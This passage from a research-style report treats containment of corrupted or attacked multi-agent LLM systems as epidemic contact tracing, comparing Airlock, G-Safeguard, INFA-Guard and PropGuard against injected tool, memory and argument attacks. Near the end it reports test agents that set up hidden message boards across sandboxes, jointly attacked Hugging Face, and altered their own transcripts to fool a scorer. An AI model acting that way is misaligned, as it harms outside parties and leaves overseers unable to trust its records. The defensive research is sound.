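| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. When the alert came at the very start, blocking the schedule let the assistant answer all 45 questions correctly. Airlock averaged nine correct answers in that case, because its order reached the schedule before the assistant read it in only one run out of five. Tracing is unnecessary if an operator can block a faulty output before it is read.

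### Full quarantine and the optimised cut

Full quarantine, Airlock's default, pauses every tainted agent and holds its output. In the smart-home service, this silences the assistant completely.

The optimised cut blocks only the routes that lead from tainted agents to protected actions. In the same service, it withdraws the assistant's permission to control the lamp but lets it keep talking to users. Nearly all of those conversations contain tainted answers, as the table shows. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the operator chose to protect and how much it values a wrong answer. When Zhan and colleagues assigned no value to tainted answers in simulations of the early alert, the cut blocked the assistant from reading the schedule in all 120 runs. When they counted tainted answers as useful work, the service gave users 13,556 wrong replies.

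In epidemic terms, full quarantine lowers R_e because a paused agent can't taint others. The optimised cut doesn't have to lower R_e, because it lets tainted agents keep tainting each other as long as none of them can reach a protected action.

### A minimum cut with five nodes

Airlock chooses which routes to block by solving a version of the minimum cut problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates one point in a network from another. A link's weight is the number of healthy tasks that would be lost by blocking it. Suppose a calendar contains a corrupted booking. A planner and a room agent are about to read it, and both send instructions to a device agent that controls a lamp. The room agent can also switch the lamp directly.

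| Link | Healthy tasks lost if blocked |
|---|---|
| Calendar → planner | 5 |
| Calendar → room agent | 4 |
| Planner → device agent | 3 |
| Room agent → device agent | 2 |
| Room agent → lamp | 1 |
| Device agent → lamp | 3 |

Blocking both links out of the calendar costs 9. Blocking everything that the planner and the room agent send costs 6. Blocking the two links into the lamp costs only 4, although it lets all three agents become tainted.

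If each link were a pipe with capacity equal to its cost, four units of water could flow from the calendar to the lamp at once: one through the room agent alone, two through the room agent and then the device agent, and one through the planner and then the device agent. Any cut must stop all four units, so no cut can have a total cost below 4.

Airlock's version is harder because one switch can block several links. For example, pausing the room agent blocks both of its outgoing links. If switches overlap across different agents, finding the optimal combination is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Most of Airlock's switches are simpler, since each affects the links of a single agent and a stronger switch blocks everything a weaker one does. For these, an ordinary flow calculation gives the exact answer in about 0.03 milliseconds.

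Airlock's estimates of how much work a cut will lose are rough. Across the main tests, they had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the work actually lost. A bad estimate can make Airlock stop more healthy work than necessary, but it doesn't make the cut less safe, because every cut Airlock considers has to close all the routes.

Orders also have to arrive in time. Airlock counts a switch as blocking a link only if the order should take effect before anything tainted could pass along that link. By default, it allows 450 milliseconds for an order to take effect. When Zhan and colleagues delayed every order by four seconds, a version that ignored deadlines let a tainted action through in one of 12 runs, while the normal version stopped every tainted action.

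### Why temporary holds come first

Agents keep working while the coordinator calculates, and logs from different computers arrive at different times. The coordinator may believe that the device agent is clean when a message from the tainted planner is already on its way. A cut based on that belief could leave a route open. Airlock therefore begins with more restrictions than it expects to need:

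1. It applies a first cut and labels the agents that taint could still reach, so that anything new they send has to pass a check. If a tainted action is imminent or the cut would come too late, it also places a temporary hold on everything leaving the tainted agents.
2. It waits until each computer has confirmed its orders and the coordinator has read that computer's log up to the moment of confirmation. It then works out again which agents are tainted and checks that no route to a protected action remains.
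3. It calculates the cheapest cut from the updated graph and releases a temporary hold only if every route stays closed without it.

An unnecessary hold delays some healthy work, but nobody can recall an announcement once it has gone out. In the main tests, the second step typically finished 0.18 seconds after the alert. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted protected action can take effect after that point if the alert names the true source and every message and command passes through EdgeCitadel. No such action took effect after that point in any of the 279 test runs that reached it. When the researchers left out the labels in a simplified model, tainted actions got through in 31 of 400 runs.

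### Comparing eight controls

The main comparison used seven workflows, each with seven agents on three sites. In one, an agent produces a wrong value that reaches another team, where a second agent uses it to command a device. In another, an outdated setting persists through a long conversation. The experimenters ran scripts instead of language models so that they knew exactly which outputs were corrupted. In 12 of the 54 runs, tainted agents also took unplanned actions and started new tasks.

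A run was clean if no tainted protected action took effect after the alert. The third column gives the median share of the threatened healthy work that agents finished without repeating it.

| Control | Clean runs out of 54 | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop all tasks planned downstream | 54 | 38% |
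| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Hold only tainted outputs and actions | 54 | 94% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 54 | 100% |

The defence G-Safeguard cuts the faulty agent's future links, which fails if other agents have already read that agent's output. Stopping the agent's team fails for the same reason when one of those readers is on another team. At a typical late alert, the fault had already reached 48 per cent of the tasks it would eventually reach. In the epidemic model, group quarantine also performed much worse when cases could spread the infection before detection.

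The results support tracing more strongly than they support calculating a minimum cut. The sixth control in the table traces taint in the same way but leaves tainted agents running and holds back only their output. It contained every fault, kept more healthy work than full quarantine and needed fewer control messages. Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the optimised cut would contain more runs than this simpler control when tainted agents started new tasks, but both contained all 12 runs. A version of the cut that chose its switches one at a time, without looking for the best combination, also kept 100 per cent of healthy work.

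### When the fault spreads as fast as possible

The optimised cut did much better in a separate test of the cross-team workflow, in which every tainted agent took unplanned actions and started new tasks. It contained the fault in all ten runs and kept 100 per cent of healthy work. Full quarantine and stopping the team also contained the fault in every run, but each kept 54 per cent of healthy work.

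Stopping the team probably succeeded here because the alert came earlier. The faulty agent tried to assign work beyond its permissions, and EdgeCitadel detected this about seven seconds before the experimenters' own alert was due. Tracing each tainted agent separately had no advantage over stopping the whole team in this test. The gain came from being able to block particular actions without stopping the agents.

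That gain may not be typical, since all ten runs repeated the same workflow. In simulations of 1,860 pairs of runs where tainted agents spread the fault, the optimised cut contained the fault in 0.9 percentage points more runs than full quarantine did, but preserved 0.8 points less of the healthy work. Zhan and colleagues consider full quarantine a good default for an ordinary fault in a small system.

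### Cancelling and rolling back in existing systems

Most operators today would have to rely on the controls built into their agent software. Zhan and colleagues reviewed seven widely used frameworks and protocols and found none that could identify and stop the agents that had read a faulty output.

One of them is Agent2Agent, or A2A, an open protocol that lets an agent delegate work to an agent built by someone else. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The sender sees the task and its progress but not the other agent's memory, tools or plans. The operator can ask to cancel a task, but the A2A specification only requires the server to attempt the cancellation. A finished task can't be cancelled, which is a problem if other agents are acting on its output.

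Zhan and colleagues ran their workflows through A2A with 42 corrupted outputs. Cancelling the faulty agent's tasks contained 12 of them, while cancelling every task contained all 42 but saved none of the healthy work that was at risk.

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, saves checkpoints as agents work. According to LangChain's *How to cancel a run*, an operator can interrupt a run, which keeps its checkpoints for later inspection, or roll it back, which deletes the run and restores the earlier state. The operator can also return to a checkpoint from before the fault and continue from there. LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that everything after the checkpoint runs again, including calls to language models and requests to outside services, and may give different results.

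In 18 runs with corrupted outputs, returning to a checkpoint contained the fault every time, and agents eventually completed nearly all the healthy work. But they kept only 16 per cent of that work from the first attempt, and they repeated 111 tasks and 25 actions outside the system. Repeating an outside action can do harm, for example by paying a supplier twice.

### Language models in four rooms

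To test Airlock on language models, Zhan and colleagues had agents prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. The room agents controlled real lamps and posted announcements, and a scripted agent ran the lobby without reading the calendar. An assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule. The 161 runs covered six setups. Five used agents based on a single model (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5), and the sixth had an Opus planner with Qwen agents below it.

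The experimenters corrupted one booking, either when the main planner first read the calendar or when a single room agent did. The agent that read the booking adopted it in every corrupted run, including all 80 with Qwen. When the planner read it first, at least six other Qwen agents then worked from the corrupted plan.

Such uniform adoption is unsurprising, because a wrong booking looks like any other and the agents had nothing to check it against. It is close to the p = 1 case in the model of Rizi and colleagues, in which quarantining healthy contacts contributes nothing. Agents adopted suspicious instructions, such as those in the experiments with self-spreading ideas, much less consistently.

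Without containment, the Qwen agents carried out 60 wrong actions after the alert, and the agents using the other models carried out 75. They carried out none under either full quarantine or the optimised cut. Zhan and colleagues checked this against a separate record of the lamps. All 1,870 recorded changes matched a command that EdgeCitadel had approved, and none of the 704 lamp commands that EdgeCitadel held back took effect.

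When the fault entered through the planner, full quarantine stopped the assistant, which left all six questions unanswered. The optimised cut kept the assistant running, and it answered every question correctly except the one about the corrupted room. The three-agent service did much worse, as every answer after the late alert was tainted and none was correct. A tainted agent can still do useful work if the corrupted content affects only a small part of its job.

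### Tracing back from a symptom

In all these comparisons, the experimenters supplied an alert that named the faulty output. An operator is more likely to notice a later output, such as the writer's draft in the software company. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between a fault's origin and its first visible symptom.

Airlock can trace backward from a symptom and rank the possible sources. In simulations, it put the true source first in 37 per cent of cases and among the top three in 97 per cent. Zhan and colleagues then ran 36 tests on the real system, each with one symptom and no healthy outputs to compare it with. All the agents on the path back from the symptom looked equally suspicious, so Airlock ranked them by distance. The symptom always came first and the true source second.

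Airlock began containment only from the top-ranked candidate, so it traced forward from the symptom. This worked in 27 of the 36 tests, because everything still at risk was downstream of the symptom. It failed in all nine tests of a workflow in which a corrupted plan had reached several branches at once, because it contained the branch with the symptom and missed the others.

The failure shows in practice why tracers go back to a source before tracing forward again. Tracing forward from every suspect on the path would have caught the other branches, but it would also have stopped more healthy agents, and that number grows with the length of the path. A source five steps back along a single chain ranks sixth by distance.

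EdgeCitadel can raise some alerts by itself. It detected 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its time limit, usually within a fifth of a second. A wrong booking doesn't exceed either limit, so catching it would require a monitor that can interpret the content. Zhan and colleagues also assume that faults don't adapt. Under this assumption, an injected instruction may mislead an agent, but the agent doesn't then try to attack or evade Airlock.

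### Sixty-three agents

Airlock's successes all come from small systems. When Zhan and colleagues tried a workflow with 63 agents, the coordinator couldn't process the logs fast enough. With the agents spread over 63 simulated sites, the coordinator was typically between 52 and 91 seconds behind. Only one of 22 runs at three scales was clean, and in total 79 tainted actions took effect after the alert.

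The coordinator decided in about half a second and its orders arrived quickly, but its graph was outdated and didn't yet show who had read what. It detected this, and never declared a fault contained or released a hold too early. The team's simulator, in which logs arrive instantly, had predicted that every run with 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten actual runs was. The simulated comparisons between full quarantine and the optimised cut also assume that logs arrive instantly. De Meijere and colleagues similarly found that assuming instant tracing in their epidemic model greatly understated the effort required.

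Zhan and colleagues say the current design is limited to roughly ten agents on three computers, and they suggest dividing the logs among several coordinators. Logging slows each hand-off between agents to 165–836 milliseconds, compared with 7–50 for A2A. This delay is small relative to the length of real tasks, and complete workflow times were within 8.5 per cent of those on A2A.

### Memories that quarantine leaves in place

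Containing an agent doesn't remove bad information already in its memory. In the smart-home service, the assistant gave no correct answers in any of the 55 late-alert runs, whichever control the experimenters used, because it had already stored the faulty schedule.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a possible next step. Its method traces which conclusions and actions depended on a faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support, and repeats only the affected steps. Someone has to identify the faulty memory first. The error also came back more often than when the agent redid more of its work.

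Airlock also cannot automatically clear an agent that reads corrupted content to fix it. In the document-revision trial, agents repairing the outdated text became tainted by reading it, and Airlock recalculated its containment 23 times during the repair. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting a person approve the repaired version.

### Why Airlock doesn't settle the question about cliques

The workflows differ in how agents depend on each other, but Zhan and colleagues never compared clustered and tree-like arrangements with the same number of contacts per agent. Their results therefore can't show whether cliques make agents easier to trace.

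Cliques also had little room to help in the small tests. Full quarantine contained every fault when the alert named the source, which suggests that the tracing probability α was close to 1 once the alert arrived. At α = 1, the tree formula gives R_e = 0 for any number of contacts. Team structure could still affect how much healthy work a quarantine interrupts. But if all five agents in a coding team have read the same corrupted notes file, tracing them one by one stops the same agents as closing the team.

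Structure could matter more in the 63-agent system, where logs arrived so late that many tainted agents acted before the coordinator could detect them. That test used a single randomly generated workflow, with no clustered version for comparison.

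## Repairing agents or cutting links instead of removing agents

Airlock quarantines a tainted agent but leaves its context corrupted. Other researchers have tried treatments that keep more of a team working: cutting the agent's outgoing messages, rewriting its replies, or correcting the source of the fault and rerunning the steps that depended on it.

### Cutting a flagged agent's links

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested link cutting on teams of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. After each round, a neural network estimates the probability that an attacker controls each agent, based on the agent's own text, the text of the agents it reads and the links between them. If the probability is high, G-Safeguard deletes the agent's outgoing links for the next round. The agent can still read messages, but no other agent reads its replies.

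The researchers used three kinds of attack, which later studies copied. Attackers argued for a wrong answer to a test question, passed on an instruction hidden in a tool's output, or repeated false documents planted in their memory. Attack success is the share of agents that behave maliciously or give a wrong answer, so it includes mistakes the attack didn't cause.

In a star layout running DeepSeek-V3, about 25 per cent of agents were wrong on common-sense questions before any discussion. After three rounds, this had risen to 74 per cent without a defence and 29 per cent with link cutting. Cutting links stopped most of the spread but didn't reduce the number of agents that were already wrong. A compromised agent may not recover by itself, as cases do in the epidemic models, so somebody still has to deal with it after the spread has stopped.

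Cutting links sometimes made matters worse. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in all four layouts tested. In the star layout, for example, the success rate was 25 per cent with the defence and 17 per cent without it. The researchers don't explain why, but the detector may have flagged healthy agents and so removed their corrections from the discussion.

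Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on teams of eight, and it carried over to teams of 20 to 80. In a team of 65, attack success after three rounds was 12 per cent with the defence and 51 per cent without it. They acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the detector finds an attacker. Link cutting did badly in Zhan and colleagues' comparison for the same reason.

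*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) removes suspect agents altogether. Its program learns to reconstruct a team's messages and links, without labelled examples of attacks, and then removes the agent that fits the reconstruction worst. In one case, it removed a malicious agent from a team of four after the first round and an agent with an invented answer after the second. The remaining two agreed on the correct answer, but the team had lost half its agents.

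Some removals were wrong. The detection rate, which gives more weight to early rounds, ranged from 67 to 95 per cent depending on the questions and the type of fault. With one attacker in a team of GPT-4o agents, GUARDIAN raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 45 to 72 per cent. However, DyLAN, which selects useful agents during a task and isn't designed to detect attacks, reached 70 per cent.

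### Agents that an attacker has converted

An attacker's victims can spread the attack themselves. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these converted agents "infected" and defines them as agents that the attacker doesn't control directly and that answered correctly at first but later give the attacker's answer. Converted agents and original attackers are both compromised, but G-Safeguard's detector was trained to find only the attackers.

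Zhou, Lu and colleagues measured the effect of converted agents by letting an attack begin and then comparing no defence, a defence against attackers only, and a defence against both attackers and converted agents. After three rounds, leaving converted agents in place had raised attack success by 11 per cent for memory attacks and 30 per cent for tool attacks, compared with treating both groups. An epidemic model would predict this, because secondary cases also infect others.

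INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it considers least suspicious, including that agent's role, memory and tools. A converted agent stays in the discussion, but a separate language model rewrites its reply. Copying suits teams in which every agent does the same job. In the software company, replacing the first worker with a copy of the documentation checker would leave the coding team short of a worker. The copy would also have anything wrong in the checker's memory.

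The contact network helps INFA-Guard find agents it missed. A converted agent must have received the fault from an agent it reads. If INFA-Guard labels an agent as converted but suspects none of its neighbours, it has either misjudged the agent or missed a source. It clears the agent if the nearest known attacker is more than two links away and the agent's infection score isn't rising. Otherwise, it flags the most suspicious neighbour.

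This is one-step backward tracing that uses a guess instead of a message record. It would be less useful in a clique, where every agent is a neighbour of every other. Once the program suspects one member, every other member has a suspicious neighbour, so the rule can't exclude anyone. The model of Rizi and colleagues doesn't include this drawback because its tracers never need to know who infected whom. An operator with timed message records could still narrow the search.

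In random layouts of GPT-4o-mini agents, tool attacks succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time without a defence, 13.1 per cent with G-Safeguard and 2.1 per cent with INFA-Guard. Attacks meant to cause wrong answers to school mathematics problems succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time with either defence. When Zhou, Lu and colleagues removed INFA-Guard's treatment step, attack success rose to 12.9 per cent, a larger increase than removing any other component caused.

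### Repairing the source and replaying what followed

In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct a fault where it entered and then rerun the steps it affected. They tested this on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in chains, trees, stars and random layouts. The agents completed three rounds of discussion before PropGuard intervened.

PropGuard stores each agent's state in each round as a separate entry, so eight agents over three rounds produce 24 entries. An entry contains the agent's reply, the messages it read, its memory and its tool results. It links to the same agent's next entry and to the next entries of agents that used its message.

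A scoring program first picks the three most suspicious entries, using only the replies. A small language model, the inspector, then starts from each and adds one neighbouring entry at a time until it decides to stop. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector on simulated attacks, rewarding it for recovering the true path of spread and penalising it for each entry it added.

Another language model judges which of these entries are harmful and whether the problem came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself. A harmful entry with no harmful entry before it counts as a source. PropGuard repairs each source, for example by cleaning a false memory or running a tool again. It then replays, in order, every later entry the source could have reached.

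The replay step is a form of forward tracing. Instead of quarantining the contacts, PropGuard makes them repeat their work with clean input.

In one example, three attackers tried to convince five honest agents of a wrong answer to a question about logical fallacies. All five started with the right answer but switched after one round. PropGuard rewrote the attackers' three opening replies and replayed the discussion, after which all eight agents answered correctly. One attacker had originally given the correct answer while arguing that the wrong one was better, so a monitor that checked only final answers would have missed that attacker.

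### Pruning against repair

Yan and colleagues also ran a version that found the source in the same way but pruned it instead of repairing it. The table shows the results in random layouts. A task counts as defended if most agents end with the correct answer or, for tool attacks, resist the instruction.

| Attack | Measure | No defence | Pruning | Repair and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers | Attack success | 45.3% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
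| Misleading answers | Tasks defended | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tool attack | Attack success | 48.3% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Tool attack | Tasks defended | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory attack | Attack success | 45.7% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| Memory attack | Tasks defended | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Pruning provides most of the protection. Repair raises the share of tasks defended by another 7 to 10 percentage points, which Yan and colleagues attribute to keeping useful information that pruning would cut off. The task percentages are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per attack. If so, repair defended four more tasks than pruning in the misleading-answers attack, which could be chance. Over all three attacks, repair defended 164 of 180 tasks and pruning defended 149, a difference that is less likely to be chance.

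The benefit could be larger in a team with specialised jobs. In these tests, every agent tried to answer the whole question, so losing one did the team little harm. If an operator pruned the planner in the software company, the workers would have nobody to give them tasks.

Yan and colleagues also tested the other defences. These are the attack success rates in random layouts:

| Defence | Misleading answers | Tool attack | Memory attack |
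|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 48% | 46% |
| G-Safeguard | 27% | 25% | 18% |
| GUARDIAN | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| INFA-Guard | 29% | 18% | 12% |
| PropGuard | 18% | 7% | 8% |

INFA-Guard still beat G-Safeguard on tool and memory attacks, which supports treating converted agents as well as attackers. But tool attacks succeeded against INFA-Guard 18 per cent of the time here and 2 per cent in its creators' tests, although both sets of tests used GPT-4o-mini agents in random layouts. PropGuard's lead also comes from its creators' own tests, and nobody else has yet repeated the comparison.

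### Why the breadth-first search wasn't full contact tracing

Yan and colleagues tested whether the trained inspector was necessary by replacing it with simpler ways of exploring. Breadth-first search, which adds the nearest entries before moving further out, comes closest to following every contact. With misleading answers in random layouts, attack success was 33.7 per cent with breadth-first search, 27.3 per cent when the search always added the neighbour with the highest suspicion score, and 18.3 per cent with the inspector.

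The search didn't follow every contact, so this result isn't strong evidence against contact tracing. It began from the same three suspicious entries as the inspector and had the same limit on how many entries it could add. In one of the random layouts, 48 of the 56 possible links between eight agents were present. A search that began with a reply from the last round would have to add about seven entries from the middle round before it reached the first round, where the attack started. If it hit the limit before then, it would miss the source.

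The starting points may also have been wrong, because they were the scoring program's guesses rather than known cases. The result therefore shows that nearness is a poor guide when an operator can check only a few contacts and isn't sure where to begin. It doesn't show what would happen if the operator knew a true case and could check all its contacts. Airlock's full quarantine, which contained every fault when the alert identified the source, is closer to that situation.

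PropGuard's inspector has an advantage in finding the source, but PropGuard then replays everything downstream, so it still relies on complete forward tracing.

### How team layout affects replay

Replay takes a lot of computation in a densely connected team. In the logical-fallacy example, PropGuard had to repair only three entries, but those three could affect all 16 entries in the next two rounds. In another example, with only 12 of the 56 possible links, the sources could affect 12 of the 16 later entries.

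With a fixed number of contacts, cliques should reduce the amount of replay. Suppose each agent has six contacts and messages all of them in every round. After two rounds, a fault could have reached 36 other agents in a tree-like network, 30 in triangles and 24 in cliques of four, because in larger cliques more links lead to agents the fault has already reached. An operator would therefore have a third fewer agents to replay in cliques of four than in the tree-like network. The same counts apply if the operator quarantines every tainted agent instead.

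None of the four studies tests this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues generated fully connected teams for G-Safeguard but report results only for chains, trees, stars and random layouts. INFA-Guard and PropGuard use the same four categories, although a random layout can be almost fully connected, as the example with 48 links shows.

GUARDIAN comes closest to testing cliques, because its agents read the other agents' answers in each debate. Zhou, Wang and Yang varied the team size from three to seven. When GPT-3.5 agents made up facts while solving mathematics problems, GUARDIAN's accuracy fell from 56 per cent with four agents to 46 per cent with seven, while a simpler version that ignored earlier rounds improved from 49 to 53 per cent. GUARDIAN's accuracy hardly changed on the other three sets of questions. Each agent also gained contacts as the teams grew, so these results don't separate the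 effect of clustering from that of having more contacts.

### When repair works and when it fails

Repair makes most sense when a team needs the agent's work and somebody can restore the agent to a clean state. *AgentSentry* (2026), which is unrelated to Agent-Sentry, describes a program that repairs a single agent. If a tool result appears to have taken control of the agent, the program cleans that result and recomputes the agent's next action. It allows the action only if the operator's policy permits it and trusted information supports its details. If no action qualifies, the agent replies without changing anything. The task can continue because the program catches the fault before the agent acts on it.

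In a team, repair also depends on finding the right source, and suspicion scores can be misleading. In one of PropGuard's examples, three agents had false memories, but the three highest scores in the last round went to honest agents, two of which were still giving the correct answer. The inspector eventually found all three attackers, but PropGuard also treated one honest agent as a source. This did little harm because the agent produced another correct reply, whereas quarantining it would have removed a working member from the team.

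Missing a source is more serious, because the repaired agents would read the same false content during the replay and could be compromised again, as in the models with reinfection. This risk is greatest in a clique, where one missed agent can reach all its teammates in the next round.

Corrupted memory can also outlast a repair. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that in all ten runs, planted instructions and preferences still affected a small Llama model after ten turns. The same model corrected planted factual errors, but two other models did not. INFA-Guard rewrites what a converted agent sends but does not clean its memory, so the agent may need correcting again in the next round.

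Asking an agent to check itself is unreliable. In the same experiments, self-reflection reduced contamination by up to 45 per cent in some models, but made no difference in GPT-4o mini and increased contamination by 14 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4. Checking the output in a separate context reduced contamination by 20 to 79 per cent. Comparing the output with outputs saved before the contamination worked better, with a median reduction of 100 per cent, but this requires an operator to save clean outputs in advance.

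*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) starts from the problem that resetting an agent's message history doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to its environment. This problem doesn't arise in PropGuard's question-answering tests, because rerunning a discussion changes nothing outside the discussion.

In the software company, an operator who found the manual at 10:30 could remove the note about the package, clear the first worker's context and replay the other seven tainted agents. The second worker would no longer read that the project needed the package, and the writer would produce a clean draft. But these repairs would not remove the two copies of the package that the workers had installed. Until somebody removed those separately, the operator would have good reason to keep both workers in quarantine, even after repairing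 them.

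## Contacts that the message record misses

Zhan and colleagues' proof that Airlock confines a fault holds only if every message passes through EdgeCitadel. If agents can also reach each other through channels that nobody logs, the fault can spread through contacts that the operator's trace misses.

### Tracing on the wrong network

In *Epidemic Contact Tracing via Communication Traces*, Farrahi, Emonet and Cebrian (2014) modelled a disease that spreads through physical proximity while tracers see only phone calls and texts. They compared the two networks using nine months of phone data from 72 students in a university dormitory. Bluetooth sensors recorded who was near whom, and the phones logged who called or texted whom. Of the links in either network, only 8.55 per cent were in both.

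In their simulations, 1,000 people had an average of ten contacts each. To create the tracers' version of the network, Farrahi and colleagues deleted an average of Z true contacts per person and added Z false ones, so the tracers' list stayed the same length. The overlap, C, is the number of links in both networks divided by the number in either:

C = (10 − Z)/(10 + Z)

At an overlap of 8 per cent, tracers know about 1.5 of a person's ten true contacts, and the other 8.5 names on their list are false. At 50 per cent, they know two thirds of the true contacts, and a third of the names are false.

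People in this model stay infectious until tracers find them through a contact or random checks. This assumption also fits AI agents, since a compromised agent may not recover by itself.

The peak number of people infected at once fell exponentially as the overlap increased. At the highest tracing rate, the peak with full overlap was about a tenth of the peak with none. The total number of infections was harder to reduce. At 8 per cent overlap, more tracing barely changed it, and the tracing rate became important only above 50 per cent overlap.

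Tracing still lowered the peak at 8 per cent overlap. In one comparison, about 300 people were infected at the peak with random checks alone, and fewer than 45 when tracers also followed contacts. This was mainly because tracing adds checks as cases rise, whereas random checking continues at a constant rate. When Farrahi and colleagues fixed the total effort, a little tracing was better than none at 8 per cent overlap, but shifting more effort to it soon made the outbreak worse. An operator who doubts the message log should therefore keep checking some agents at random.

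### When a whole channel is missing

Farrahi and colleagues deleted contacts at random, but a message log is more likely to miss a whole channel. If nobody logs who reads the coding team's notes file, the log misses every contact made through that file.

Gaps in the message record remove much of the benefit of cliques. In the model of Rizi and colleagues, tracers who miss a contact once may still catch it at the next exposure. If the contact happens through an unlogged file, tracers miss it at every exposure.

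The table shows how much difference this makes in that model, with six contacts per agent and p = 0.5. In the last column, tracers catch every agent exposed in a logged clique and none exposed in an unlogged one.

| Clique size | Contacts tracers must catch if misses are random | Cliques that must be logged if whole cliques are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (tree-like) | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 53% | 60% |
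| 4 | 42% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from how far a fault spreads in an unlogged clique. In an unlogged clique of four, one compromised agent eventually compromises an average of 2.25 others, and each carries the fault into one more clique. The outbreak therefore dies out only if fewer than 1/2.25, or 44 per cent, of cliques are unlogged. In triangles, the average is 1.25 others, and each carries the fault into two more cliques, so the limit is 1/2.5, or 40 per cent.

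Cliques of four had an 18-percentage-point advantage over the tree when misses were random, but only a four-point advantage when whole cliques were missing. If every contact transmits (p = 1), the pattern of misses makes no difference to the threshold.

Published tracing models rarely include both clustering and separate networks for tracing and spread. De Meijere and colleagues, for example, list both among the features they leave out.

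### Channels between runs meant to be separate

An operator may not know that a channel exists. Developers often test agents by running many tasks at once, each in its own container (a closed-off software environment). Wu and colleagues at Tencent audited 14 such deployments in 15 public code repositories. They read the default settings and launch files, and tested selected channels and isolation settings in five local experiments.

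The clearest channel was in mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents. Its default settings put separate containers on the same network, and the researchers passed three newly generated strings from one container to another. Setting the receiving container's network to "none" closed the channel, but the container could still run local commands. Another tool, Harbor, gives each project its own network, and a similar transfer failed there.

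Runs that share files or accounts can still be in contact after the network is closed. In the scoring program for the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, different attempts at a task used the same workspace, and one could overwrite another's files. In a set of web-browsing tests, separate runs used the same accounts on the same sites. Anything one agent writes there could remain when another starts later, so two agents could be in contact without running at the same time. Wu and colleagues identified this last channel only from the source code, and noted that the tests' scheduling rules limit it.

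The researchers distinguish a possible channel from an actual contact, which occurs only when an agent reads what another has left. No language models took part in the audit, and in the mini-SWE-agent test the researchers supplied the address. The audit therefore doesn't show that agents would find these channels, although the adoption rates in RogueHandoff-20 suggest that many would act on an unsafe plan that reached them.

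### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many of them communicated through an internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. Some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated an attack by AI agents. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part.

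OpenAI had already halted similar activity once. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first messages between agents on this service to May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found that agents were using it as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' heavy use caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline the next day and paused some tests. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July newly started agents were messaging each other again.

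Erasing the messages was like clearing the corrupted line from the software company's notes file. The erasure failed because the new agents didn't need the old messages. METR found that these agents set up one channel on 8 July, and that about five hours later another agent, unaware of it, set up the main board. Tracing back through that agent's messages would not have led to an earlier case.

The agents had their training and their tasks in common. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the earlier board existed. A later review found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. The agents were also stuck on similar problems. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

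After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 20 July it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. This went beyond contact tracing because it stopped all agents running that model, whether or not they had been in contact. If a fault comes from the model, arranging agents in cliques does little to contain it.

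### How complete was the record?

METR's investigators reconstructed the incident by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

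An operator could use the same method to estimate how many contacts a log misses, but only for known channels. METR also found agents exchanging files through outside services. No sample of messages from the board would have revealed those exchanges. METR's investigators believe that these other channels carried a small minority of the communication.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts were also wrong in places because agents had altered the record of their own actions. All the alterations METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive an automated scorer, not human investigators. Even so, a tracing system needs logs that agents cannot change. Zhan and colleagues assume that a fault will not try to evade Airlock, which may not hold for agents like these.

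### Influence that a data log doesn't show

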